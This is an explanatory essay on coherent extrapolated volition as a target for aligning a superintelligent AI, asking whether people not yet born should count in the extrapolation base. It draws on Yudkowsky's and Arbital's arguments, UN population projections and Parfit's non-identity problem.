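# Representing future generations when humanity's values are extrapolated for AI

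## What is being extrapolated, and what would it mean to count future people?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do, assuming its makers could get it to do whatever they chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected for longer, and it would act on the wishes that people shared under those conditions, rather than take orders from its programmers or follow a moral code they had written.

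Philosophers call this approach indirect normativity because the designers specify a way of finding out what to aim for, not the aim itself. Later writers on AI often mention CEV in order to depart from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, counts CEV as an early version of indirect normativity but does not assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the framing as not very useful. Both papers doubt that humanity has one goal for an AI to find. A different doubt concerns who counts as humanity. Yudkowsky starts from the people alive at one moment, yet what the AI then did would shape the lives of everyone born afterwards and help to decide who is born.

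### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an imaginary man, Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him, because Fred wanted the diamond. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision and the wish for box B his volition.

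Here the step from one to the other is too short to notice. In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he is asked what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. To answer, he would need years of education, including answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and today's Fred might not easily recognise the Fred who emerged. Different courses of learning would also produce different Freds with different answers. Still, today's Fred has wishes that bear on the question. He would not want a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

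A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an AI could rely on its estimate of that volition. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.

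### The clauses of CEV

The definition of CEV combines several conditions, and Yudkowsky explains each. The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more." "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, a person with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with ropes and sticks would see a simpler plan and prefer it after another week's thought.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" lets an AI set aside some of what people now want. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The clause also matters for future generations, because someone who gives them little thought but wishes they cared more would enter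 the extrapolation as the more caring person.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating each person in isolation. People change one another's minds, so an AI would have to model their arguments and their influence on each other as well as their private reflection. Real people who spent fifty years growing up together would also have children and argue with them. Yudkowsky does not discuss whether such children would appear in the model, or what standing their opinions would have.

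A further condition, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", gives people a say over which of their own desires are included. If Fred would not want his hatred to influence the result, it should be left out.

Extrapolated people would still disagree about many things, so the proposal requires coherence, meaning that the AI acts only where their volitions agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement of the proposal, gives two examples. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would not want to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about the best pizza toppings, so the AI should leave toppings alone.

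Coherence depends on how strongly and clearly people hold a preference, as well as on how many hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled preference among 60%. His rules require wide agreement to steer humanity into one narrow future, but much less to rule out one narrow disaster. Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI should keep options open. If almost nothing coheres, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before finishing the essay, and suggested that they might belong to a later arrangement rather than the first one. Any version, however, measures agreement among some set of people, and a wish that nearly all of them share could be a minority wish in a larger set.

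### A starting point that can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky presents CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want next. If its volition were extrapolated, humanity might choose a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. The programmers therefore need only a starting point good enough for humanity to correct.

This offers an easy answer to complaints that some beings are left out. Yudkowsky's answer for chimpanzees is to start with the humans who exist today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship in the next round. The same procedure could include people not yet born. If it would be right to include them, better-informed people would presumably see that and vote to do so.

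Two admissions in the same essay make this less reassuring. First, Yudkowsky accepts that the initial conditions have a large effect in practice, because different reasonable starting points may lead to different end states, each stable and satisfactory by its own standard. A procedure that began with only the living might settle into an arrangement they endorse, while one that began with a wider group might settle into a different one, and neither group would have a reason to change it. Second, he treats it as a real possibility that a selfish majority would rewrite the procedure to include only themselves. People left out at the start can enter later only if those already inside agree to admit them, which is a weaker position than being included from the start.

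### Two ways to matter

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose minds the extrapolation starts from. In the 2004 essay it consists of "those billions now in existence", and Arbital likewise specifies currently existing humans. This includes babies and members of uncontacted tribes, so people belong whether or not they can vote or have heard of AI. The base excludes the dead and other animals. Supporters justify limiting the base to living humans mainly on grounds of fairness and keeping the peace among people who could otherwise fight over the AI.

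If the base consists of living people, the designers must fix who is in it at a particular moment, the snapshot. Future people are those born after the snapshot. This line is sharp and somewhat arbitrary. Delaying the snapshot by one day in 2026 would add about 363,000 newborns and remove about 174,000 people who had died, based on the United Nations projections reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024).

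People outside the base can still affect the result if people inside it care about them. A seven-year-old can't vote, for example, but the child's parents can, and they may vote for better schools even if their taxes rise. The child then has indirect weight, because the child's welfare affects the result only through voters' concern for it. If the law instead gave every child a ballot and appointed someone to cast it on the child's behalf, children would have direct weight. Direct weight is the influence a person has by being counted in the base or by having a representative with a share of the decision.

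If parents are loving and sensible, the two systems may produce the same schools. The results differ when parents put their own pensions first, or when they love their child but are wrong about what is good for it. The difference is clearest when a child has no parent on the electoral roll. Almost everyone born in 2090 will be in that position relative to a snapshot taken today, because almost none of their parents have been born yet.

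The comparison is unfair to CEV in one respect. Its voters would be parents who knew more than they do on polling day and were closer to the people they wish to be. Such parents might care a great deal about their descendants. Arbital argues that a small group with a strong wish to protect animals could prevail if the rest of humanity had little to gain from hurting them, and a minority devoted to posterity might also prevail where the majority had little at stake. The argument is weaker where protecting later generations requires a substantial sacrifice from the living.

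Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, discussed future people early on in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and one option Gabriel considers is an AI that serves people's interests. Its designers would need a principle for deciding whose interests count, and Gabriel asks whether to include only people now alive or also those not yet born. In a footnote, he leans towards basing the case for future people on the value they have in their own right, because present people's concern protects them only to some extent and probably weakens as they grow more distant.

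That judgement appears in a footnote, without a worked-out argument. Gabriel is writing about the preferences and interests of present people and does not suggest that they have been extrapolated. Extrapolation might strengthen a concern that is weak today. Having value of one's own also does not settle whether one should be a source of the values that the AI extrapolates. Arbital makes this distinction for animals, arguing that people may be right to care about an animal's welfare and still have good reason not to let its extrapolated wishes help govern the world. Similarly, somebody could hold that a person born in 2090 matters exactly as much as a person alive now, and that the living should still make all the decisions.

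Should people not yet born have direct weight in the extrapolation? If not, would living people's extrapolated concern for them be enough?

### How many people are at stake

About 8.3 billion people are alive now, according to the United Nations estimate in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated) reports that some 132 million people were born and 63 million died in 2025. In the United Nations' medium projection, births rise slightly to nearly 136 million a year around 2040 and then fall to 110 million in 2100. The yearly figures that StatisticsTimes lists for 2027 to 2100 add up to about 9.3 billion births, so future people born this century alone would outnumber everyone in a base fixed today. By 2100 any surviving member of that base would be at least 73 years old, and nearly everybody younger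 would be living in a world that the AI had shaped without consulting them.

The later part of that sum is uncertain. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The figure for 2100 is about 700 million lower than the UN's projection a decade earlier, and over that decade its estimate of the chance that growth would end this century rose from around 30% to 80%. The demographers name the number of children yet to be born as one of the main sources of uncertainty. Even for 2050, the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a range from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion.

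Newer projections are lower still. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the population peak at 2056, about three decades before the United Nations does, as Aris reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). Much depends on countries where women already have fewer than two children on average, where the United Nations assumes a slight recovery. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fitted a model to 236 countries and found a country-specific downward trend in 219 and no sign of levelling off in any. They see no economic force that would return fertility to 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. If they are right, the century will bring fewer births than the 9.3 billion in the medium projection, but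 future people would still outnumber the living unless the shortfall exceeded a billion.

All these figures apply to a world that carries on much as it is. An AI powerful enough to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition could change how long people live, how many children they want and where they can settle. Yudkowsky, looking well beyond this century, writes of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives". Both the number of future people and their identities therefore depend partly on the result of the extrapolation. This makes it hard to say that a choice wrongs people who would never have existed had it gone differently. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

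## Why do the main proposals count only people now alive?

Yudkowsky limits his extrapolation base to the six billion people alive in 2004, though he admits that the octillions who might live later may seem "weightier by far". He argues that the six billion "carry the seed complexity" and that at least some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs. He adds that future generations could still rethink those decisions, and that people alive now would create those generations or live long enough to belong to them.

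He writes little more about the unborn specifically. Arbital gives a fuller defence of starting CEV from "existing humans" and considers several other groups: mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, and the dead. It also explains why living people with no power belong in the base. It has no entry for people not yet born, so readers have to piece together the case for leaving them out from its replies about the other groups.

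The designers themselves must decide whose minds the AI starts with, because it can't begin to extrapolate until they tell it. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, calls this the question of standing. He separates it from measurement (how to find out what those people value) and aggregation (how to combine the results).

### Minds that exist and minds that don't

The phrase "seed complexity" is easiest to understand alongside Yudkowsky's objection to giving an AI a short list of moral principles. He argues that human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, and that a designer who captured only ten would build an AI that ignored the rest. Nobody has the complete list, and the closest thing to it is in people's heads, so the AI would start from a model of each person's mind. Yudkowsky compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current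 self. Someone who will be born in 2090 has no current self, so the AI could not extrapolate their values this way.

Read this way, the base includes only living people because that is where the information is, which implies nothing about how much anyone matters. This assumes that a good model of the living would contain enough information to work out what their descendants would value. That is plausible for broad drives, which descendants will inherit along with their genes and much of their upbringing, but less so for opinions that later people will form through events that haven't happened yet.

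The base already includes many people whose brains would give the AI little information. Yudkowsky worries that a literal extrapolation of a six-month-old might produce a strange "super-infant" rather than an adult, because what turns babies into adults lies in their genes and their parents, not in their psychology. To extrapolate an adult, the AI would have to fill in an upbringing from its general knowledge of how children grow up. A baby due next month is in nearly the same position as one born last week. The AI would have no genome and probably no living parents to go on for a person born in 2090, so it could model only the range of people who might be born.

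In Yudkowsky's scheme, people can be counted even if the AI can model them only roughly. The AI would estimate the wishes of a population, and he suggests that crude guesses about individuals might be enough to predict some of those wishes. He also considers what the programmers might do if the volition of living humanity turned out to be cruel. One fallback he lists is to extrapolate an "imaginary civilization" of genetically diverse people chosen for their niceness. If an AI could start from people who don't exist, the lack of a brain to scan can't by itself rule out the unborn. But this would give the designers an awkward amount of freedom, because their choice of imaginary people would determine much of the result.

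### Leaving the living to correct the list

Arbital gives a different reason for starting with a small group, using mammals as its example. If including mammals is a mistake, their wishes become part of the process that should detect it. Extrapolated humans can notice the opposite mistake and admit mammals later, because extrapolation is meant to find such errors. Yudkowsky makes a related point about adding extra rules to the first version of the AI, which he expects to be harder to remove later than to add.

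The asymmetry is less clear for future people. If leaving them out is a mistake, the living would have to correct it against their own interest, at least where both groups could use the same resources. Readers of the proposal have also objected that this reply assumes what it should prove. An appeal to what living people would decide cannot explain why only their preferences should count, even if they value their descendants.

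Arbital answers that complaint by arguing that if nearly all extrapolated humans would decline to include mammals, then including them was not right in the first place. Many people will not accept this answer, which relies on a theory of ethics that accompanies CEV. According to the theory, someone who asks what is right is asking what their own extrapolated volition would favour. Anyone who believes that the unborn have claims on us whatever we might conclude will reject the theory, and the answer with it. Even those who accept the theory face a difficulty. It ties rightness to each person's own volition, whereas CEV acts on what most volitions share, so a minority could be right by the theory's standard and still be overruled.

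Supporters of CEV have described how a living majority might harm beings who do not yet exist. Yudkowsky imagines a selfish 80% who vote for a rule that anyone with computing power may use it as they like, even to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. Only the 20% of voters who care about fairness lose anything by the rule, so it passes. In Arbital's version, 90% of humanity would allow people to own artificial beings as slaves. The victims in both stories have no vote because, like future people, they do not yet exist when it is held. Yudkowsky still thinks it dangerous to alter the first version of the AI to prevent such a vote, because the designers' fix would introduce its own errors and might rule out something that made more sense than they realised.

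People who care about future generations can then only use their own influence to help them. Arbital describes this with a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for someone torn between moral theories. The theories are delegates in a parliament, and a delegate who cares intensely about one issue can concentrate limited influence on it. In the same way, a vegan could use a share of humanity's decision to protect animals. Arbital considers it fair that the vegan would have to give up bargaining strength to do this. People who want to protect future generations could have to give up a lot of theirs, because each has only one share for everything they care about, and the billions of future people they speak for add no shares.

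Advocates for animals compare leaving them out to building an AI that extrapolates only men's values. After enough reflection, men might treat women exactly as they should, and women might lose nothing. Hardly anyone would accept the arrangement, because men might also fail to get there, and including women from the start would remove the risk. The analogy fits the unborn better than it fits animals in one respect, since people born later will be as able as we are to reason about how to run a world. But women, unlike the unborn, already exist and can state their wishes before anyone switches the AI on. Humans have also harmed farm animals on a scale that has no parallel in how they treat their grandchildren, so relying on goodwill is probably less risky for descendants than for farm animals.

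### Strange minds in the base

Arbital also raises the concern that some candidates for the base would want alien or terrible things. It compares what intelligent beings elsewhere might want to the wishes of an ichneumon wasp, a parasite whose young eat other insects alive. It describes this concern as weakest for dead humans. Future people would presumably resemble us closely at first and less over time, especially if they altered their own minds.

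The strangeness of future people's values is a poor reason to exclude them, and Yudkowsky gives the best argument against using it. He is sure that something about the future will horrify people today even if all goes well. The America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, he writes, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He raises this while discussing whether the programmers should look at the AI's plans before letting it act, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Excluding later people from the base because their values might shock us would come close to giving the past that veto.

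In 2023 the proposal's author added a more exact version of this worry to Arbital, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the parliament's members bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator by lot. Suppose also that 1% of them sincerely want everyone else to live in Hell, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If everyone else would get Heaven under any other dictator, a failure to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them, slightly less than nothing. The 1% can then demand the whole future in return for not creating Hell.

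The note treats this as a decisive reason to avoid that bargaining rule, which would also be dangerous with a base of only living people. Still, the example shows how much harm a few members could do under a badly chosen rule. Living people's character is at least settled when the AI takes its snapshot, while future people's character depends partly on what the AI does afterward.

### Why not count only the builders?

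If it is safest to begin with a small group and let its members admit others, the people who build the AI could begin with only themselves. Including everyone else might be a mistake, and if the builders would choose to do it after long thought, their extrapolated volitions would do it for them. They could also care about other people's welfare without wanting those people's wishes to govern. Arbital draws this parallel itself and accepts that the fears of making an error permanent and of alien wishes would support a base of only the builders as well as they support a base that excludes other mammals.

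Its reply is that the builders have no special right to decide. From a programmer's point of view, one person's belief about whom to include deserves no more attention than another's, and the aim is to be fair and to avoid a fight over who rules the world. Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion by imagining that terrorists are programming the AI. Most of us would advise them to distrust their present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation, rather than follow their own principles carefully. He takes the same advice himself. He tells those who would rather own the world outright that he will delete their names from any advice they give him, so they should recommend a general policy.

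Arbital does leave the builders and their backers one safeguard, intended for the case in which most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI would work through it in this order:

1. It extrapolates everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors separately and lets them accept or reject the first result as a whole, without amending it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if they held unchecked power.
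4. The contributors accept or reject this second result, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

Whether this would help future people depends on who counts as "others" in the third step. Arbital does not discuss someone who is fair to everyone alive but indifferent to anyone born later. Its example of what could go wrong is the enslavement of artificial people who do not exist at the time of the vote, which suggests that the filter ought to cover such indifference. But the filter operates only if the contributors reject the first result, so future people would still depend on living people to care about them.

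Yudkowsky uses the test with the terrorists only between contemporaries, but it extends easily across time. Suppose people in 1800 had been about to build such an AI and could have asked us for advice. We might have told them to extrapolate everyone then alive, if we were confident that we could live with the result. Most of us would have felt safer if they had found a way to give us a say. If we should take the advice we would give, we owe the people of 2200 the same effort. A serious objection is that our existence was not guaranteed in 1800, so we are imagining ourselves advising people who might have built a world without us. But that objection concerns contingent people, not the danger of making the extrapolation base too wide.

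### A line that people can agree on

The case for the living-only base thus rests mostly on fairness among living people and the wish to avoid a fight. Arbital calls this base a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, meaning an option that people settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to find it obvious. Two friends who lose each other in a strange town, for example, may both go to the main square. Arbital compares the agreement to one between two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither will let the other's figure be programmed into an AI, but both may accept an AI that weighs the evidence. Similarly, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition instead of Bob's, but all three can accept an AI that follows everyone's.

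The agreement leaves out other mammals because they neither sponsor nor permit the project, and they won't be angry if somebody takes over the world. The dead have a stronger claim, since Arbital concedes that some of them contributed, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, and that their wishes would not be especially alien. But the living can vote to include them later, and if they don't, the dead won't be able to object.

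Arbital relies on two purposes for the base, preventing a fight and being fair. They lead to the same answer for nearly everyone alive, but to different answers for people not yet born. The unborn can't protest while people are deciding what to build. Unlike Szilard, who is dead, they will be around afterwards and may well rebuke us, but by then the AI will be in control and the rebuke will threaten nobody. Their complaints therefore don't matter if the aim is to prevent a fight, but fairness doesn't seem to depend on when someone complains.

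Arbital includes small children and frozen patients who might one day be revived, even though they can neither support the project nor obstruct it. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the powerless dead, that relatives of those left out might take offence, and that including everyone alive keeps the boundary simple. It adds that these people will be present in the future, so it seems unfair to shape that future without considering their wishes.

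That last reason applies at least as well to the unborn as to children. A person born in 2090 may spend a whole life in the world the AI has made, while a voter who is 85 at the snapshot may see only a few years of it. The concern about relatives applies more weakly. Expectant parents might be offended on behalf of a child due in March, but few people have strong feelings about a particular great-grandchild. Simplicity counts against including the unborn, because nobody can list them or say how many there will be. A child alive today will also be part of the future unless something goes wrong, whereas the AI's choices help determine whether a given unborn person will ever exist.

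The group of people who count also changes over time. Arbital proposes that people agree now on what others should do with an AI they build later, so the base will be whoever is alive then. Everyone now under 22 was unborn when Yudkowsky wrote about six billion people, and could not have asked to be included, yet they would all belong to a base fixed today. An agreement among living people therefore already includes some who could not take part in it, as long as they are born before the snapshot.

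A reader's comment beneath the Arbital article disputes that the living are an obvious choice of group. The commenter invents five people with different preferences. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob wants it for every creature the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence, while Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thinks none of these rules is compelling enough to rule out the others.

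If each future person had a vote, large families and countries with high birth rates could expect more votes. Countries where births are falling would have a reason to object, which would lead to the kind of quarrel the agreement was supposed to prevent. This problem arises only if weight is assigned to particular lines of descent. A share held for later generations as a whole would not favour any family or country, and it is harder to see why the living would fight over it, except that it would make their own shares smaller.

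The same commenter's deeper objection is that preventing conflict requires giving each party enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile, and some parties could cause far more trouble than others. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project most needs. The aim of preventing conflict therefore seems to support Carol's rule better than Alice's.

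This dispute came up again in the comments on *Moral Alignment*, a post which argues that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, because an AI aligned only with humans might leave factory farming as it is. One commenter replied that the choice of whose values to extrapolate has nothing to do with moral status. The commenter argued that humans are a natural coalition who control what future AI systems will care about, while animals are not people one has to coordinate with and can be looked after by the humans who care about them. A footnote to the comment added powerful AI systems as possible partners. That standard could include AI systems while excluding people who haven't been born yet.

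A second commenter doubted that bargaining would lead to equal votes for all humanity, and expected heads of state and the staff of AI companies to get far more influence than everyone else. The defender of the coalition answered that any reasonable division is so much better than a struggle for control that people should support the simplest one, which gives each living person one vote. The essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* is more pessimistic, predicting that power politics, economics and Darwinian selection will decide what happens and that CEV will almost certainly never be carried out.

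If the defender is right about the stakes, the argument from peace is strong even from the point of view of the unborn. They too would lose everything in a struggle that ended in catastrophe, so they might prefer a workable agreement that left them out to a fairer one that collapsed. But this supports excluding them only if including them would make the agreement collapse, which none of these writers shows. The coalition argument also explains why the living can get away with limiting the base to themselves, but not why doing so would be right.

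### Would another generation reach the same answer?

This would matter much less if a good extrapolation gave the same result whichever generation it started from. In an online debate about CEV, one critic argues that modern Westerners would probably hate even an extrapolated version of what Europeans wanted in 1300, and that our descendants might hate the result of extrapolating us. A defender replies that the extrapolation has to be good enough to prevent this. An extrapolation that good would supply most of the content of the answer itself, so the starting generation would make little difference.

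Arbital gives a similar example, in which the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. They could have avoided this by noticing that people change their minds and asking the AI to extrapolate their wishes. Arbital explains that they couldn't simply have asked it to predict what people would believe a thousand years later, because the AI's own actions would affect those beliefs. If it did nothing, people might have damaged their minds by then while trying to improve them. The Greeks would have needed some standard for telling progress from other change. Arbital also holds that if our descendants would predictably want something different in a million years, we ought to take that into account. Its disagreement with those who would give the unborn direct weight is about how to take those wishes into account.

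Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove disagreements that come from factual mistakes, poor thinking or impulses that people would rather be without, which is a reason to expect some convergence. Much of our disagreement with people from 1300 could have these causes. For example, someone who wanted heretics burned because he believed it saved other people's souls might stop wanting it if he lost that belief. But learning all the facts might not change the mind of someone who valued obedience to lords for its own sake.

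Critics doubt that the process is so orderly. Which arguments persuade a person may depend on which ones they heard first and what mood they were in, and these small differences could grow over years of reflection. Much of the change between the Greeks and us also came from particular inventions and upheavals, so extrapolated Greeks would have ended up where we are only if history could hardly have gone differently. Yudkowsky does not promise convergence either. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single unifying theory of morality for everyone to find, and he accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable results.

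If the starting group hardly matters, the convergence reply would also justify extrapolating only the builders, or one sensible person, which its supporters don't want. They could answer that convergence might fail, and that including everyone alive is insurance against that. But the unborn need that insurance too, and may need it more, because only living people can object to the procedure before it starts.

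Generations that agreed completely about values could still conflict over resources. Suppose there are 100 units of some resource to divide between the living and the next generation, and the benefit to each is the logarithm of its share, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. Both generations hold the same principle that everyone's life should go well but people may count their own benefit double. The living would keep about 67 units and leave 33, while the next generation, applying the same principle, would want the reverse. Reflection would not resolve this conflict unless it also led people to stop favouring themselves.

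Such divisions would still matter even if a superintelligence produced enormous wealth. The commenter who invented Evelyn accepts that abundance would resolve them as far as people want happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about the world at large, and satisfying any of these takes resources that someone else would use differently. One generation might want a distant planet left untouched while another wants cities on it, and no amount of wealth would satisfy both.

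Later people might not be able to reverse the choice. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition would replace the first version of the AI with one that had a built-in Bill of Rights, and that this might bind every later system forever, "even if we change our minds later". He refuses to write such rights into the first version himself because he would expect to get at least three out of ten wrong. He is more willing to let extrapolated humanity write them because he thinks it would be wiser than he is. But only the people alive at the snapshot would be included in that decision, and nearly everyone the rights governed would be born after it.

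## Can people have a claim on a choice that decides whether they exist?

A woman born in 2110 might resent living under rules that an AI had based on the values of people alive in 2026. But she might not have grounds for complaint, because if the AI had followed different rules, she would almost certainly never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

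### The young mother

Parfit imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives it a bad start in life, and most people think she should have waited. But if she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she has could never have had the better start. If its life is worth living, her decision has not made it worse off, and we can suppose that nobody else suffers either.

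The puzzle arises because five claims look reasonable one by one but cannot all be true:

1. A different egg and sperm would have made a different person.
2. The girl's child has a life worth living.
3. A choice is bad for someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. A choice is wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist.
5. The girl's choice is wrong.

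The first three imply that her choice is bad for nobody. The fourth then implies that it isn't wrong, which contradicts the fifth.

*Exploring Repro‐Timing Harm and Benefit*, a 2025 paper on assisted reproduction, calls the first claim the origin view. Some philosophers reject it and argue that the same child might have grown from different cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* responds with the question of whether a man's first child, born years earlier to another woman, could have been the same person as his later child. Hardly anyone can believe that, so most answers to the problem give up the third, fourth or fifth claim instead.

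### From one child to everybody

In Parfit's second case, a society can either conserve certain resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. It also changes how people live, and therefore whom they meet and when they conceive. After a few generations, the people alive are not the ones who would have existed under conservation. If their lives are worth living, depletion has made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

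Parfit sorts choices by their effect on who will live. In a same-people choice, the same people will ever exist whichever option we take. In a same-number choice, the number of people stays the same but not all of them will be the same people, as when the girl will have one child either now or later. In a different-number choice, the total changes too. In *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, Rendall (2011) turns the girl's case into a different-number choice by supposing that she will become sterile at 15, so she must have this child or none.

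Large policies nearly always change both who is born and how many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a 2014 European Commission estimate that the Erasmus programme, which sends European students abroad, might have led to more than a million births, though it was never a population policy. Rendall describes a country that builds nuclear weapons instead of enlarging its army. Young men who would have been conscripts take other jobs, meet different women and have different children, and within a few generations almost the whole population consists of people who would not otherwise have existed.

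An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated volition would alter far more than student exchanges. Even if it directly altered few conceptions, its effect on who exists would spread quickly. Suppose it altered one conception in ten in each generation, and people paired off at random. A child would have existed without the AI only if both parents would have too and the AI had not altered the child's conception. Children who would have existed anyway would make up 90% of the first generation, 73% of the second, 48% of the third, 21% of the fourth and 4% of the fifth. One in ten is far too low an estimate, because a split-second delay is probably enough for a different sperm to reach the egg.

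Jörg Tremmel disputes this reasoning in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *The scope of the non-identity problem* (2019). He argues that, by the standards of causation that lawyers and scientists use, a given climate policy often has an insignificant influence on who is born. Jonas Harney replies in the same issue that almost any small act may affect the identity of distant people, and Thomas Bontly finds that climate policies have a highly significant effect on who is born. Tremmel's doubt is reasonable about one policy among thousands of other influences, but much weaker for an AI system that might reorganise work, medicine and migration at once.

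### Being harmed and being left out

Suppose that the AI starts from living people only, and that the woman born in 2110 has a good life. If a wider extrapolation base would have led the AI to act the same way, leaving her out made no difference to her. If it would have led the AI to act differently, she would not have existed. Either way, she cannot say that her exclusion made her worse off.

There are some exceptions. If two bases led the AI to act alike until 2150 and differently after that, people already alive in 2150 could compare their two futures in the ordinary way. People in the womb at the snapshot, about 100 million at present birth rates, could do the same because they have already been conceived. Someone whose life was not worth living could object whatever the alternative was.

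For everyone else, the complaint of harm fails. But people can object to being left out of a decision without showing that it made them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gives the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates Smith's right not to suffer racial discrimination.

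Smith, however, existed when the agent refused and could have had the ticket. If the AI had included future people and acted differently as a result, the woman born in 2110 would never have existed to benefit. She seems to be claiming something that nobody could have given her. She can avoid this problem only by making a more general claim, that the procedure should include people born later, whoever they turn out to be. The designers can honour that claim, in which case the people who then exist have no complaint about exclusion. If they don't, a different set of people will exist who do have that complaint. A further difficulty is how to count votes when the result decides who the voters are.

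People born later have no rights yet, but they will have rights when they live, and present acts can violate those rights. Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, adapts a case in which someone hides a bomb in a kindergarten with a timer set for six years. The bomb kills five-year-olds who did not exist when the bomber set the timer, and the bomber plainly wrongs them.

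It is less clear what kind of right could be at stake. Some philosophers hold that having a right means being able to demand or waive its enforcement, and people in 2110 cannot do either with us. Others hold that a right only has to protect its holder's interests. On this second view, future people have rights against us, but an interest in having enough to eat does not by itself entitle anyone to a share in the decision. Michael Rose and Jonathan Hoffmann, who edited the journal issue in which Tremmel and Harney disagree, come closer to supporting such a share. Rose points out that political decisions do not treat citizens' interests as those of particular individuals anyway. Hoffmann would set aside future people's identities and consider their status as human beings and citizens. Similarly, a parliament could reserve a seat for a region without knowing who would live there.

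Only people who will exist at some time can have a claim on a choice that decides whether they exist. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, and people who never exist have no "ghostly" complaints. But if someone is created and suffers, that person exists and can object. A representative of future people would therefore have grounds to oppose creating miserable lives but, on this view, no grounds to demand that the AI create as many happy people as possible.

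### If identity makes no difference

Parfit answers his own puzzle by giving up the fourth claim, that a wrong choice must be bad for someone. He imagines a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that would disable their children, and treats it. The second tests women before they conceive and advises those with a similar condition to wait two months until it has gone. Both would prevent the same number of disabilities. If the government cancelled the first, some people would have a disability they could have been born without, but if it cancelled the second, the people born disabled would not have existed had their mothers waited. Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worth funding. On his No-Difference View, our reasons to improve future lives are just as strong when our choice also decides whose lives they will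 be.

This gives a simple verdict on depletion, but it leaves open how to compare populations of different sizes. If we add up everyone's wellbeing, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can rank above a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. If we take the average instead, adding people whose torment is slightly milder would count as improving a world in which everyone lives in torment. Nor can we simply give priority to the worst off, since someone who is never conceived is not badly off. *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*, a 2026 paper, notes that Parfit himself wrote that his principles of priority do not apply when different people would exist in different outcomes.

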